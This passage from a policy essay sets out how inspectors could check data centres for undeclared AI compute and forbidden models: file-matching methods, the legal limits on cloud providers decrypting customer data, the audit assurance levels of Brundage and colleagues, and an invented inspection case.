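The simplest method is shrouding, which means covering sensitive equipment or turning off screens before inspectors enter. It works well for a whiteboard or an unusual cooling system. But a sheet over a rack can also hide 32 chips, so inspectors would need to measure the rack's power use or have someone both sides trust look underneath.

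Inspectors can also agree to receive only a yes-or-no answer. A program could compare a tenant's files with a list of forbidden hashes and report whether there was a match, without showing anyone the files. Both sides would need to trust the program. The tenant would worry that it secretly copied data, and the inspectors would worry that the tenant had altered it to always report no match. They could examine the code together beforehand and test it on a file that should produce a match.

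*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test of similar technology. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried OpenMined's PySyft software with secure areas on H100 chips that protected both sides' information. So far this has worked only on small systems not in commercial use. It is promising for audits in which the company cooperates, but it may not work on an operator's own servers during a surprise inspection.

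Inspectors' equipment is another risk, because a laptop can carry malicious software in or weights out. One solution is to keep the equipment at the data centre, where both sides would check it before its first use and seal it between visits. Inspectors would leave with only the agreed results. This is practical at a declared site that inspectors visit regularly. At a newly discovered site, they would have to bring equipment, and the tenant could reasonably insist on keeping or wiping any storage device once inspectors had preserved the evidence their order covered.

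If inspectors have to read files, an independent filter team can separate the relevant ones first, as Judge Kozinski recommended in the baseball drug-testing case. In 2019, the Fourth Circuit objected to a filter team of government employees reviewing a law firm's emails for legally privileged material. It held that deciding what was privileged was a judge's job. Most model weights are not privileged, but a court would probably still trust an outside expert it had appointed more than it would trust an investigator's colleague.

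Brundage and colleagues find similar arrangements in company mergers. The buyer's "clean team" studies the other company's secrets in a controlled "clean room", and its members take no part in business decisions that could exploit what they learn. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI auditors use monitored devices, work on the company's premises, and face penalties for leaks. These precautions should deter leaks by a professional auditor with a reputation to protect, but they are weaker protection against an inspector who works for a foreign intelligence agency.

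Classified work is the hardest to accommodate. The government could send inspectors with security clearances, but foreign inspectors would not have them, and export controls may limit what foreigners can see. Foreign inspectors might have to stay outside the room and measure how much power it draws. They could then detect that a supposed office was using a megawatt, but they couldn't tell whether a secret cluster was military or commercial.

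These risks justify much stricter limits on searching files than on counting chips. An inspector who counts servers learns roughly how much computing power a company has, which is commercially sensitive but seldom disastrous. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. There is no comparable precedent for safely letting an inspector copy the weights of a frontier model.

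### Encrypted customer data

Cloud providers may be unable to check on their customers, even if a regulator requires this as an alternative to visiting the building. Lu (2025) explains why in *Compute Monitoring*, a student article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers keep their own encryption keys and offer confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide data from the provider even while a chip is processing it.

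A law could require providers to build a way around these protections. Lu argues that this could violate the Fourth Amendment, because a private company that searches someone's files at the government's direction can become a government agent. Federal law makes online companies report child abuse images they know about but doesn't make them search for any, so in *United States v. Miller* (2020) a federal appeals court held that Google was not acting for the government when it checked files against hashes of known images. Lu doubts that this reasoning would protect a law that made cloud providers inspect training data, because providers do not appear to inspect it for their own purposes now.

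Lu also compares encrypting a file to locking a container, and argues that customers who encrypt their files have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption can't create that expectation, partly because it resembles writing in code or a foreign language. Lu replies that the Supreme Court has since given digital data more protection. The later decision in *Chatrie*, which protected location data held by Google, strengthens her reply. But Lu accepts that the Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect records of how much computing power a customer bought or used.

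Lu also objects that forcing a provider to write decryption software would be compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Some courts have treated computer code as speech, and she thinks a provider's encryption also expresses its public commitment to privacy. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the courts never settled the question.

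The First Amendment argument seems weaker than the Fourth Amendment one. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that performs a function, and a tool for opening files looks more like the second kind. Lu contrasts a narrow order to unlock one phone with a backdoor into every customer's account, which she thinks would be far too broad.

Supporters of checks through cloud providers can reply that most of these checks don't require a backdoor. Heim and colleagues argue that providers could probably tell from the records they already keep whether a customer was training a large model and how much computing power it had used. They compare cloud providers to banks and airlines, which already have to verify customers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse service. They think that, with more research, confidential computing might also let customers prove further facts about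 their work without revealing their data.

Lu would accept much of this. She recommends limiting reports to objective measures of computing use, and acknowledges that giving the regulator less information makes the scheme less useful. The records wouldn't show which model a customer ran, so the regulator might need the customer's files as well. A search warrant for one customer's account or cage avoids Lu's main Fourth Amendment objection, because a judge has already found probable cause. But a warrant doesn't make files readable if only the customer can decrypt them.

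### How much confidence an audit can give

A company might offer an independent audit to show that an inspection is unnecessary. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence such an audit deserves. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What auditors do | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test one system for a few weeks or months, relying heavily on what the company tells them | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
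| AAL-2 | Spend months checking internal documents, computing records and staff accounts | Undisclosed training runs and systems | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Monitor the company for years, with authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Add unannounced site inspections, hardware tests and several independent teams | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

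Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They describe AAL-3 as very difficult at best today and AAL-4 as infeasible. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

An AAL-2 audit is therefore poor evidence that a company has no hidden cluster. An AAL-3 audit should reveal major undisclosed training runs, but 750 chips might be too few for such a run. Only AAL-4 is meant to detect relatively small hidden jobs. Similarly, Baker found that an early IAEA nuclear inspection system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

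Brundage and colleagues also say that auditors should draw adverse conclusions if a company refuses access without a good reason. A US regulator couldn't get a warrant based on that refusal alone, because refusing a voluntary search does not create probable cause. The auditors' other findings, such as an electricity bill too high for the declared chips, would be much more useful to a judge.

### The invented case

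Suppose electricity and tenancy records have led investigators to one of the 40 buildings, a data centre with 1,000 racks. They have a criminal warrant for a 24-rack cage on the second floor, which the operator rents through a shell company. The warrant covers the chips, the forbidden model and the related logs, and lets inspectors disconnect the cage.

The inspectors arrive without warning, unplug the cage's network cables and leave the servers running. Since the warrant covers the whole cage, they don't need to sample. They find 94 servers with eight H100s each, or 752 chips in total. That is about 11.9 million TPP, so the operator did not have to declare the cluster. One more server would have brought the total to 760 chips and just over 12 million TPP.

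An outside expert compares the files on the operator's drives with a list of hashes and a reference copy of the forbidden model, and tells investigators only which files match. Encrypted drives stay sealed until a judge decides what to do with them.

Inspectors also notice a network cable running from the cage to the third floor. The landlord's records show that it leads to a single rack in another tenant's name. A 95th server in that rack could be part of the same cluster, but the warrant doesn't cover it. Inspectors can ask the landlord to preserve the door and power records for the rack, but they must go back to the judge before opening the rack.
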